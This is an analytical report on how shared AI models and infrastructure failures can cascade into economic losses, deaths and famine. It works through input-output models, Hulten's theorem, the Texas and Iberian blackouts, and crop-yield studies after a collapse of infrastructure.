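Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on AI-related cascades sparse. Only 23 of the 226 sources they reviewed deal with how failures spread between systems. The CrowdStrike outage shows that shared software can fail in many places at once, but no AI model caused it.

A shared model also makes backups less useful. Suppose a hospital has two control systems, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures instead come from an AI model they share, both fail on about 11 days in 10,000.

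A shared supplier can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike did when it withdrew its update. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger of sharing a supplier depends on whether the affected systems can still receive the correction.

### A weakness in shared mathematics

Organizations that use different software from different suppliers can still share a weakness if the software relies on the same mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some online encryption methods while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies said the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

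On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. That reaction was a logical dependency, since prices moved on news of a weakness that had caused no reported outages.

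Banks, hospitals, phone companies and power grids all use cryptography to check who sent a message and keep its contents secret. A serious flaw in a widely used method could therefore expose all of them at once. Buying from several suppliers would not protect them if every supplier used that method. The companies have not named the algorithms that have these weaknesses, so the number of sectors affected is unknown.

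This kind of flaw also takes longer to remove than a bad update. Nobody can withdraw a mathematical result, so each organization has to replace the affected cryptography in its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several more years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Smaller organizations with older equipment may well need longer. The companies found the weaknesses before any reported harm, which gives defenders a head start of unknown length. Their statement adds that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

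### Speed of failure and speed of repair

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could also make cascades faster. When a failure takes hours to spread between physical systems, people have time to respond. But automated systems that act on each other's outputs could pass on an error before anyone examines it. AI systems meant to protect a network might also make a disturbance worse if they react to each other's corrections.

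Physical cascades can already happen faster than people can respond. In the Iberian collapse, no operator could have diagnosed the problem and connected the remaining reactors in 24 seconds, with or without AI in the system. AI is more likely to change the slower stages, such as scheduling power stations, rerouting deliveries or deciding which phone masts to keep running, where people now have hours to notice a mistake.

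The branching model can include this race between failure and response. If a failed component causes λ new failures per hour until someone isolates it, and isolating it takes T hours, then

r = λ × T

Suppose each failed component causes an average of 0.3 further failures per hour until it is fixed, which takes three hours. Each failure then causes 0.9 others on average, and the expected total is 10 failures, including the first. If automation doubles the hourly rate, each failure causes 1.8 others, and the cascade can grow until no components are left to fail. If AI tools instead halve the repair time, each failure causes 0.45 others, and the expected total is fewer than two. If both happen, the average returns to 0.9. Nobody has measured how much AI changes either the failure rate or the repair time in real infrastructure, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

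In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also argued that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of them sell AI tools for this work.

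Thapa and colleagues would measure T as the whole time from the start of an incident to its containment. This includes the time taken to detect the fault and the minutes or hours in which an operator checks the alert, works out what it means and gets permission to act. A tool that finds a fault in one second saves little time if approval takes an hour. Letting the tool act without approval would remove that delay, but a false alarm could then shut down working equipment.

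Faster diagnosis would probably not have shortened either restoration by much, because the Iberian operators had to restart their grids in stages and technicians had to fix many of the crashed computers in person.

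## From failed sectors to lost output

Models of cascades estimate how much of a power grid or phone network fails, and for how long. Economists convert that damage into money by tracing how one industry's losses spread to others. A factory without electricity stops making parts, its customers run out of parts, and the factory stops buying steel. This approach is more systematic than using the cost of a past hurricane as the estimate, but the results depend heavily on how easily businesses can replace what they have lost.

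### Leontief's table

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output model, which starts from a table of what industries sell to one another. Here is an invented economy with two sectors, electricity and "industry" (every other business). The figures are in billions of dollars a day and exclude what each sector buys from itself.

| Seller | Sales to electricity | Sales to industry | Sales to final buyers | Total output |
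|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Industry | 0.2 | 0 | 19.8 | 20 |

Final buyers, mostly households and governments, spend $20.2 billion a day, which is the economy's gross domestic product (GDP). GDP leaves out the $0.8 billion that the sectors spend on each other's products, because the prices of finished goods already include it.

Each dollar of industrial output takes 3 cents of electricity (0.6 / 20), and each dollar of electricity takes 20 cents of industrial goods (0.2 / 1). Leontief's model treats these proportions as fixed. The output of all the sectors then has to satisfy

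x = Ax + f

where x is the list of outputs, A is the table of fixed proportions, and f is the list of final purchases. In words, each sector makes what other sectors use up plus what final buyers want. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The inverse equals I + A + A² + …, so it adds up purchases, the purchases needed to supply them, and so on, much as the branching model adds up rounds of failures. If final buyers want another $1 billion a day of industrial goods, power companies have to produce about $30 million more electricity. They need $6 million of industrial goods to do it, so industry's output rises by $1.006 billion.

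### The inoperability model

Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, dates the disaster version of this model to his work with Jiang in 2001. It replaces output with inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that it cannot produce. A sector that normally makes $100 of goods and now makes $90 has an inoperability of 0.1. The equation has the same form as Leontief's:

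q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists the inoperability of each sector, c\* lists the direct losses from the disaster, and A\* shows how much of one sector's inoperability passes to another.

Suppose a cyberattack directly removes 30% of electricity output. Industry loses 0.6 of any electricity inoperability, and electricity loses 0.1 of any industry inoperability, perhaps because power stations run short of parts and fuel. Then

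q(electricity) = 0.3 + 0.1 × q(industry)

q(industry) = 0.6 × q(electricity)

The 30% loss of electricity cuts industry's output by 18%. That cuts electricity by another 1.8 percentage points, which cuts industry by another 1.08 points, and the rounds quickly become negligible. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a total loss of 0.3 / (1 − 0.06), or about 32%, for electricity, and therefore about 19% for industry.

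In *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Disaster Impacts on Nashville Metropolitan Region*, Santos calculates each sector's loss by multiplying its inoperability by its normal output. Electricity loses $0.32 billion a day and industry loses $3.83 billion. Santos notes that sectors can rank differently by inoperability and by monetary loss. Here, electricity has the higher inoperability, but industry loses 12 times as much money. Adding the two losses would count some electricity twice, since its cost is part of the price of industrial goods. Without the double counting, GDP falls by $3.97 billion a day, or about 20%.

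### How duration drives the total

The basic equation has no dates in it. Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, point out that it gives averages over time and over a whole region, so it can miss a concentrated local loss or a slow recovery. They describe a multi-regional version and a dynamic one. The dynamic version, as Santos writes it, is

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

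The part in brackets is the gap between a sector's present inoperability and the level that current conditions would produce. K is the share of that gap that closes in each period. (Santos describes K as negative or zero, but the equation produces a recovery only if K is positive.)

Suppose the direct loss of 30% lasts for 3, 30 or 90 days and then ends. Both sectors have the same K, and their inoperability reaches 32% and 19% immediately. The total loss of GDP is:

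| Share of the gap closed each day (K) | 3-day outage | 30-day outage | 90-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $28 billion | $135 billion | $374 billion |
| 10% | $94 billion | $201 billion | $439 billion |
| 2% | $422 billion | $529 billion | $767 billion |

The peak damage is the same in all nine cases, but the total loss varies by a factor of 27. After electricity's direct loss ends, industry takes about nine days to get within 1% of normal output at the fastest recovery rate, about seven weeks at the middle rate and more than eight months at the slowest. A three-day outage with the slowest recovery loses more output than a 90-day outage with the fastest. An estimate that gives only the share of the grid that fails therefore leaves out most of what determines the total loss.

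K is also hard to know in advance. Analysts usually calculate it from an assumed recovery period, so the model converts that assumption into dollars without testing it.

### Lost customers and lost supplies

The 0.6 in the example is a judgment about how badly industry needs electricity, not a figure from an input-output table. The early inoperability model described this kind of physical dependence, which proved very hard to estimate. *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input-Output (I-O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism* (Santos and Haimes, 2004) instead used published data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which made the model practical but changed what the coefficients mean.

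*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), which estimates losses from power outages, gives the standard conversion:

A\* = x̂⁻¹ A x̂

where x̂ is a matrix with each sector's output on its diagonal. For any two sectors, the result is the share of the seller's output that the buyer purchases. In the invented economy, industry sells $0.2 billion of its $20 billion of output to power companies, so the coefficient for electricity's effect on industry is 0.01, not 0.6. The coefficient for industry's effect on electricity is 0.6, because industry buys 60% of the power.

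With those coefficients, a direct loss of 30% in electricity reduces industry's output by only 0.3%, compared with 19% before. The 0.3% is the business that industry loses because power companies buy less from it. It doesn't include the output lost when factories stop because they have no power, which would be most of the damage in a real blackout. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* describes its results as upstream losses, meaning losses to suppliers.

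Santos acknowledges that the basic model represents a cut in supply as a "forced" cut in demand, and presents the dynamic version as a way to describe disruptions more explicitly. But if the dynamic version's coefficients still come from sales, recovery rates alone are not enough to determine which factories need power.

The model can also overstate losses, because its equation allows inoperability to exceed 1. In the first example, a direct loss of 95% of electricity gives a total loss of 101%, which is impossible. Analysts also overstate losses when they enter a sector's whole observed loss as the direct loss, because the observed loss already includes some of the knock-on effects that the model adds again.

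### Stocks, substitutes, prices and bottlenecks

Businesses adjust to shortages in ways that the fixed proportions rule out. They can use up stocks, which delays the damage, or prevents it if the outage is short. They can also switch suppliers. In June 1999, a gasoline pipeline in Washington State ruptured and stayed shut for more than a year. Haimes and colleagues report that tanker trucks and barges carried the gasoline instead, and that retail prices rose. The basic model allows for neither the switch nor the price rise, so it would not count the trucking companies' extra income against the loss.

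Bottlenecks increase the loss. A carmaker that cannot get a $5 chip may be unable to finish a $40,000 car. The loss then depends on the value of the car, so it can be thousands of times larger than the missing chip sale.

Stéphane Hallegatte's adaptive regional input-output model (2008) addresses several of these problems. Each sector has a production capacity, which the disaster can reduce. Shortages affect a sector's customers as well as its suppliers. Customers can look for supplies outside the region, and sectors in high demand can gradually produce more than usual. Hallegatte applied the model to Hurricane Katrina's effects on Louisiana and estimated total losses of $149 billion, including $107 billion of direct losses. In simulations of larger disasters, total losses grew faster than direct losses and were about twice as large once direct losses passed $200 billion. A later version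 of the model added inventories.

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted economists to ask which inputs businesses need to keep producing. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler and Pangallo, 2021) built on earlier disaster models and used a survey in which industry analysts said which inputs were absolutely necessary for each industry's production over a short period. If a steel mill gets 70% of its usual electricity and 90% of its iron ore, and both are essential, it can make only 70% of its usual steel. If the mill loses its management consultants, it can carry on, but a model that treats every input as essential would shut it down.

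An earlier version of that work, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), found that shortages of critical inputs can make the damage grow much faster than the initial shock. A shock can take days or weeks to pass through several layers of suppliers, and output can take months to settle. The paper makes the strong assumption that losing a non-critical input doesn't reduce output at all. A model of individual Hungarian firms, *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023), makes the weaker assumption that losing a non-essential input reduces output in proportion to the input's importance.

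Supply and demand can also fall together, as *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) describes for Germany, Italy and Spain. An airline with enough staff for 70% of its flights and enough passengers for 50% flies 50%, so it loses 50% of its output. Adding the staff and passenger shortfalls would put the loss at 80%, so modelers have to determine which limit applies in each industry.

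Pichler and Pangallo found that output multipliers, the usual measure of how strongly an industry affects the rest of the economy, were only mildly useful for predicting the impact of a shock. This counts against ranking infrastructure by its position in a standard input-output table. However, their list of essential inputs may not suit a long disaster, because a power station can run without maintenance contractors for a week but probably not for a year.

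### When a sector's sales predict the damage

For small shocks, economists have a much simpler rule. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, explains a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a sector becomes slightly less productive, in an economy where every business takes prices as given, then

percentage fall in output = (sector's sales / GDP) × percentage fall in the sector's productivity

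*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2%. The size of the fall doesn't depend on the supply chains behind the technology.

Businesses buy electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs. If they lose a little electricity, they give up the uses they value least, which are worth about the price of the power, so the price measures the damage. After a large loss, they also have to give up uses worth far more than the price, such as running a furnace or a hospital ward.

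Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity production with Walmart. The sales of each are about 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. Baqaee and Farhi show that this is only an approximation, and that it gets worse as the shock grows. A more accurate version is

log Y ≈ λ log A + ½ (dλ / d log A)(log A)²

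where Y is total output and A is the sector's productivity, both measured relative to normal, and λ is the sector's sales divided by GDP. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second depends on how λ changes during the disruption. If Walmart had to close stores, shoppers would go elsewhere and its share of spending would fall. If electricity became scarce, its price would soar and its share would rise, as Baqaee explains in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). The second term therefore makes the loss of electricity more costly and the loss of Walmart less so.

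Baqaee and Farhi's simplest case shows how large the error can be. Suppose that labor cannot move between sectors and that output combines electricity with everything else:

Y = [0.96 + 0.04 × A^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how easily other goods can replace electricity. Hulten's theorem is exact, in logarithms, when θ is 1. When θ is close to 0, almost nothing can replace electricity. The formula gives these losses of total output:

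| Fall in electricity | θ = 1 (Hulten's theorem) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 29% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 26% | 86% |

Small power cuts are of almost no use for estimating θ, because the results for them are nearly the same in all three columns. Baqaee and Farhi cite estimates of the elasticity between inputs that are well below 1 over a business cycle, and sometimes close to 0. The elasticity is probably even lower over a few days or weeks, because factories need time to install generators.

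The oil crises of the 1970s provide some empirical evidence. World oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further loss of oil would then have done about four times as much damage as the same loss in 1972. Taking this into account, Baqaee and Farhi raise their estimate of the effect on world output from 0.23% to 0.61%. That is still small compared with the worst figures in the table, but the world never came close to losing half its oil.

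The inoperability example implies that losing 30% of electricity would reduce GDP by about 20%. Hulten's theorem would put the loss in the same economy at less than 2%. The difference comes almost entirely from assumptions about how well factories can manage without power, which neither model estimates for a national outage lasting months.

Lost output also depends on whether the shock hits one company or a whole sector. Baqaee and Farhi note that companies within a sector can usually replace each other, while the products of different sectors often cannot. If one power company fails, its neighbors may be able to supply its customers, but they can't if they have all failed together because they use the same faulty AI model. A common-cause failure can therefore reduce output far more than the same companies would by failing one at a time.

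Hulten's theorem can fail even for small shocks. It describes an economy that has fully adjusted, whereas an outage does much of its damage before anyone can adjust. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows that the theorem also breaks down when firms carry debt and have incomplete information, and that the true effect then depends partly on how much they have borrowed. Baqaee describes a further problem using data on Belgian manufacturers, whose unit costs rise by about 0.3% for each 1% of their suppliers that disappear and remain higher for years. An outage that bankrupts suppliers could therefore keep reducing output long after the power returns.

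### A cyberattack on payments

The best-known estimate of this kind for a worldwide cyberattack comes from the insurance market Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They modeled an attack on a major payment system and estimated that the world would lose $3.5 trillion of GDP over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The total is about 0.6% of world output over that period.

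The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities:

| Severity | Loss over five years | Probability | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% | About $45 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |

The odds of "1 in 30" are for the mildest of the three versions of the attack, though news reports could easily attach them to the $3.5 trillion. The chance of an attack of any of the three severities is about 1 in 25, and the expected loss is $140 billion. The period these probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's describes them as chances over the next five years, but also labels the events 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year, which would make them yearly chances. If they are yearly, the expected loss over five years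 is closer to $700 billion.

In the scenario, the companies under attack have to stop work and pay for repairs. Businesses that depend on the payment network then cannot operate normally, productivity falls, and consumers lose confidence. In Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, most of the shock falls in the first year, and the economy is assumed to recover fully by the third. As in the two-sector example, the total loss depends on the assumed recovery time. If the disruption took twice as long to fade, the loss would roughly double.

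Lloyd's considers the scenario extreme because most payment companies run their own software and share few dependencies, so an attack would have to be very sophisticated to disrupt the whole system. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker if banks now rely on a few AI suppliers, or if their separate software uses the same flawed cryptography. Lloyd's also concedes that there are few precedents for estimating the scenario's cost or probability.

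GDP misses much of the harm such an attack would do. If hackers steal a family's savings, the money changes hands, and GDP falls only to the extent that the family spends less. If a patient dies because a pharmacy cannot take payment, GDP falls very little. Overtime pay for the technicians who repair the system adds to GDP, although their work only restores what people had before. A $1,000 loss also counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one.

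Governments are preparing for attacks of this sort. On October 16, 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 countries would hold exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that finance ministries and central banks will use the exercises to test their procedures and revise their crisis manuals, and that private banks may take part. According to Radiocor's *G7*, the communiqué from the meeting said only that ministers had discussed how advanced AI affects cyber risk and how to prepare together. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had not set a date for the exercises, although a G7 group had already simulated a large cross-border cyberattack in May.

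Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the planned scenarios resemble catastrophes insurers have modeled for years. The exercises could improve those models if they show how long banks would take to restore their systems, which is important and poorly known. Recovery may not be short. Colliander reports that Sweden's financial regulator reviewed 50 firms and found weaknesses in plans for continuity, crises and recovery. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that banks can no longer assume their defenses will withstand AI-driven attacks.

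### Where output stops being a usable measure

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up very different goods at market prices. This works while prices still reflect what people would give up to get each good. In the example with θ at 0.1, a 30% shortage of electricity would raise its share of all spending from 4% to 51%, and a 50% shortage would raise it to 96%. Any government would ration power and control the price to prevent this, and the official price would then be a poor measure of what the missing electricity was worth. In the limiting case where nothing can replace an input, Baqaee and Farhi find that its relative price becomes infinite and that Hulten's approximation is useless even for small shocks.

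Markets can also stop working while people go on producing and sharing goods. If payment systems fail for months, neighbors may trade food for fuel or give it away. Little of this would appear in GDP, so GDP would overstate the fall in output. GDP could also understate the loss if a government records full production at a factory whose goods never reach anyone who needs them.

The most serious problem arises when people cannot survive without the missing goods. Farming accounts for about 1% of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem, losing half the harvest would reduce output by less than 1%. But people would starve if imports and stocks could not fill the gap. Haimes chose case studies with "large potential financial effects, as opposed to life or death", including an attack on the United States with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electrical equipment over a wide area.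 The losses could be mainly financial if the outage lasted a few days, but not if it stopped water pumps and food deliveries for months.

Output per person can be even more misleading than total output. If a disaster kills a tenth of the population and reduces output by a tenth, output per person doesn't change.

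## From lost services to deaths, and from collapse to extinction

Deaths therefore need a separate estimate, which the economic models can't provide. A day without electricity may reduce a country's output by about as much in mild weather as in a hard freeze, but many more people die in the freeze.

When several services fail at once, some losses kill sooner than others. Loss of heating or cooling can kill frail people within a day or two, and patients who rely on home oxygen or regular dialysis may survive only about as long. Lack of water is usually the next danger, because taps run dry once pumps stop and storage tanks empty, and people can survive only a few days without drinking. Hunger takes longest to kill, because shops and homes hold some food and most adults can live for weeks without eating. Researchers have mostly measured deaths in blackouts that lasted hours or days, so there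 is better evidence about deaths from cold and lost medical care than about deaths from lack of water or food.

### The Texas power failure of February 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid and left millions of people without electricity in freezing weather. The state's final count was 246 deaths (Svitek, 2022). Insurance Journal (2022) reports that hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they lost dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22 people, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10, and falls and other injuries nine. None of the 246 deaths was attributed to thirst or hunger.

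The true toll was probably about three times higher. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal times. It fitted a trend and a seasonal curve to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, used them to predict deaths in 2021, and subtracted the prediction and the recorded COVID-19 deaths from the actual total. This left 702 excess deaths in Texas in the week ending February 20, with a range of 426 to 978. The official count at the time was 151.

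Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on that analysis, later put the figure at 814, though he told state lawmakers that it was "very, very preliminary", according to KUT (2022). Karlinsky attributes most of the deaths to the power failure rather than the cold. He points out in HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) that neighboring states also had bad weather but kept their power and had no such rise in deaths.

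The state counted only deaths in which a medical examiner or coroner said the freeze had played a role. A coroner may record a heart attack without knowing that it followed a night in an unheated house, and BuzzFeed News found that deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week. Delayed deaths are even harder to count. HPPR reports that Manjula Shah of Austin died of hypothermia and is on the official list. Her husband, Lalji, died four months later, and their daughter believes that losing his wife hastened his death. The official list omits his death, as would an estimate of excess deaths for that week in February.

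No fixed multiplier converts an official count into a true toll. According to Karlinsky's *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*, the original official toll was 64 after Hurricane Maria caused long power cuts in Puerto Rico in 2017. BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths in about six weeks, 15 times as many. For Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 people in Texas that year, the same method showed no clear excess. Ordinary weekly variation in deaths can hide a toll of that size.

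Nursing homes allow a more direct comparison, because some lost services in the Texas storm and others nearby did not. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* covers 1,174 Texas homes, 231 of which reported losing power or water. Residents of those 231 homes died at a higher rate than residents of the others.

The Iberian blackout was much shorter and came in mild weather. Spain confirmed seven deaths and Portugal one. Four of the eight were caused by carbon monoxide or fires when people improvised heat, light or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 or older accounted for more than half. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring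 all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier made a similar estimate of 147, but with a range of −35 to 330, which includes zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Portugal.

They also found no clear excess of deaths in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died just a few days early, leaving fewer deaths later in the week. The data are also too noisy to rule out a lasting effect.

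Scaling these figures by duration would not reliably estimate deaths in a longer outage. The Spanish blackout lasted about 10 hours. A 90-day outage would be 216 times as long, which would imply about 36,000 deaths. That could be too high, because many of the frailest people would die early on, leaving fewer people at high risk. It could also be far too low, because people could run out of food over 90 days, which nobody in Spain did in 10 hours.

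### Harvests without industry

The largest outage researchers have studied is global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which electricity and the industry that depends on it fail across most of the world for months or longer. Possible causes include coordinated cyberattacks, a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home. Repairs could be slow if the cause destroys equipment, because large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to build.

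Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what such a loss would do to corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometers across and fitted a regression for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Yield is the harvest per hectare. The x terms describe each cell's nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery use, temperature, moisture and soil, and the β terms are their estimated effects. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. They then replaced today's inputs with what farmers would have after the catastrophe and calculated the new yields.

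In the first year, farmers could still run their machines, because the world's diesel stocks exceed what farms use in a year. They would have only about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, and electric irrigation pumps would stop. People would slaughter most livestock for food, which would reduce the supply of manure. From the second year on, farmers would have no fuel, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides. They would plow with cattle, and the cattle's manure would supply about eight kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

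| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Industrialized regions lose the most because they use the most inputs. The equation uses logarithms, so losing an input cuts yields by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Losing machinery cuts soybean yields by 36%, so a mechanized field that yields three tonnes would lose about 1.1 tonnes, while a field that farmers already plow with oxen would lose nothing. In later years, average yields fall by about 48% in North America and Oceania, 44% in Europe and South America, and about 26% in Africa. Some parts of central Europe could lose 75%.

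Moersdorf and colleagues think real losses would be larger. They had no worldwide data on crop varieties, seed supplies or farmers' knowledge of older methods. Most corn farmers plant hybrid seed that companies breed to do well for one season, and seed saved from that crop may do badly. An earlier study, which assumed a return to preindustrial farming, estimated that yields would fall by 60%. The result for rice is also doubtful, because the regression implies rice yields would rise by over 10% without pesticides.

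The regression compares places that differ today, so some of the gains it attributes to fertilizer may come from better roads or richer farmers. That could make the estimated losses too large. But production also depends on how much land is farmed. If farmers without tractors could work only 80% of their land, a 48% fall in yield would become a 58% fall in production.

### Imports

Many countries also depend on imported food. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied the later-year yields to a network of international trade in the same four crops. Each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields, so a country that loses 30% of its wheat yield ships 30% less wheat to every customer. Most countries lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. For wheat, the usual loss is 20% to 30%, although a few African and European countries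 lose 40% to 60%.

Farms that use few inputs are less affected, but they are usually not very productive, and the countries that rely on them seldom export much. Most of the biggest exporters have heavily industrialized farming, so African countries would suffer more than you would expect from their own harvests.

Jehn and colleagues also modeled a nuclear war whose smoke blocks sunlight and reduces wheat yields by a similar amount. Most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports. The cold would hit a few major exporters especially hard, whereas a loss of infrastructure would spread the damage more evenly.

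The trade model assumes that exporters share their losses with foreign customers. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. After a 40% loss it has 60 tonnes. In the model it still exports 18, which leaves 42 at home. A government facing hunger would probably keep all 60. Jehn and colleagues left out such reactions to keep the model simple, so their figures for lost imports may be too low even if their yield estimates are right.

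### From a yield loss to a death toll

A 45% fall in the harvest does not mean that 45% of people starve, because people eat only part of what farmers grow. Much of the rest becomes animal feed and fuel.

In an example with invented numbers, a country's crops contain 100 units of calories. People eat 60, and 40 go to animal feed and biofuel. The animals return 5 units as meat and milk, so people get 65 in all. After a 45% loss, the harvest contains 55. If people eat all of it themselves, they get only about 15% less than before.

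Rationing might cover a gap of that size. Rodriguez, who studied whether humanity could survive a collapse, calculates that limiting people to 2,100 calories a day would leave an average surplus of about 20% in countries that now eat more. That limit is the standard for refugee food programs. Wasting less food would also help, since many rich countries waste about a third of theirs.

Who gets the food matters as much as the total. Few people need to starve if everyone eats 15% less, but 1.2 billion die if 15% of the world's 8 billion people get nothing. Export bans can cause hunger even when the world has enough food, because each government that stops exporting gives others a reason to do the same.

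The world normally holds enough food for four to seven months, so stocks would delay shortages. They would last roughly 9 to 16 months if they had to fill a 45% gap, and 27 to 47 months if they had to fill a 15% gap, assuming that the food does not spoil and that someone can deliver it. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues, but once fuel runs out, a city of ten million would need its grain to arrive by cart, sail or some other means that few cities now have.

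Researchers have also proposed resilient foods, which people could produce when normal farming fails. Several of these, such as protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, are meant for disasters that block sunlight but leave factories working, so they would be of little use without electricity. Extracting nutrients from leaves needs only simple equipment, but few people do it now.

Farmers could reduce the danger beforehand by relying less on bought inputs, but organic farms may need more land for the same harvest, and some alternatives need far more labor. Livestock involves a similar tradeoff. Feeding grain to animals wastes calories in a normal year, but in an emergency people could eat that grain instead. A country that had already given up meat would have less feed to divert to people.

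The number of deaths therefore depends on choices that crop and trade models don't include. The same harvest could lead to a hard year of rationing or to a famine that kills more than a billion people.

### Three sizes of disaster

Even such a famine would leave billions alive. Rodriguez considered whether the survivors of a disaster might still die out in its aftermath, and estimated the chance that civilizational collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting worldwide loss of government, industry and basic services, with survivors remaining. The estimate does not cover how long rebuilding might take.

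| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling, perhaps a lingering disease | "Fairly unlikely" |

The 50% case could be a pandemic. Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, but considers what would happen if it did. Remaining supplies would feed billions of people for several months to a year. Many would die in fights over food, perhaps leaving 10 million to 100 million people. The supplies might last these survivors up to a decade, and they could use that time to learn to farm, hunt and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming and would have less to learn.

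A commenter objected that this death toll is far too high. If half the population dies and nothing else changes, each survivor has twice as much stored food, and people can keep the best half of the farms and power plants running. Another commenter replied that workers might refuse to go near each other during a pandemic that deadly, so the plants might stop anyway. The disagreement changes the estimated death toll by billions but hardly affects the chance of extinction.

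The 90% case could be a nuclear war that blocks sunlight. Models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest cooling of 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere, but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. Farming would probably still be possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia. Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive the famine and fighting. The cold would last ten years at most.

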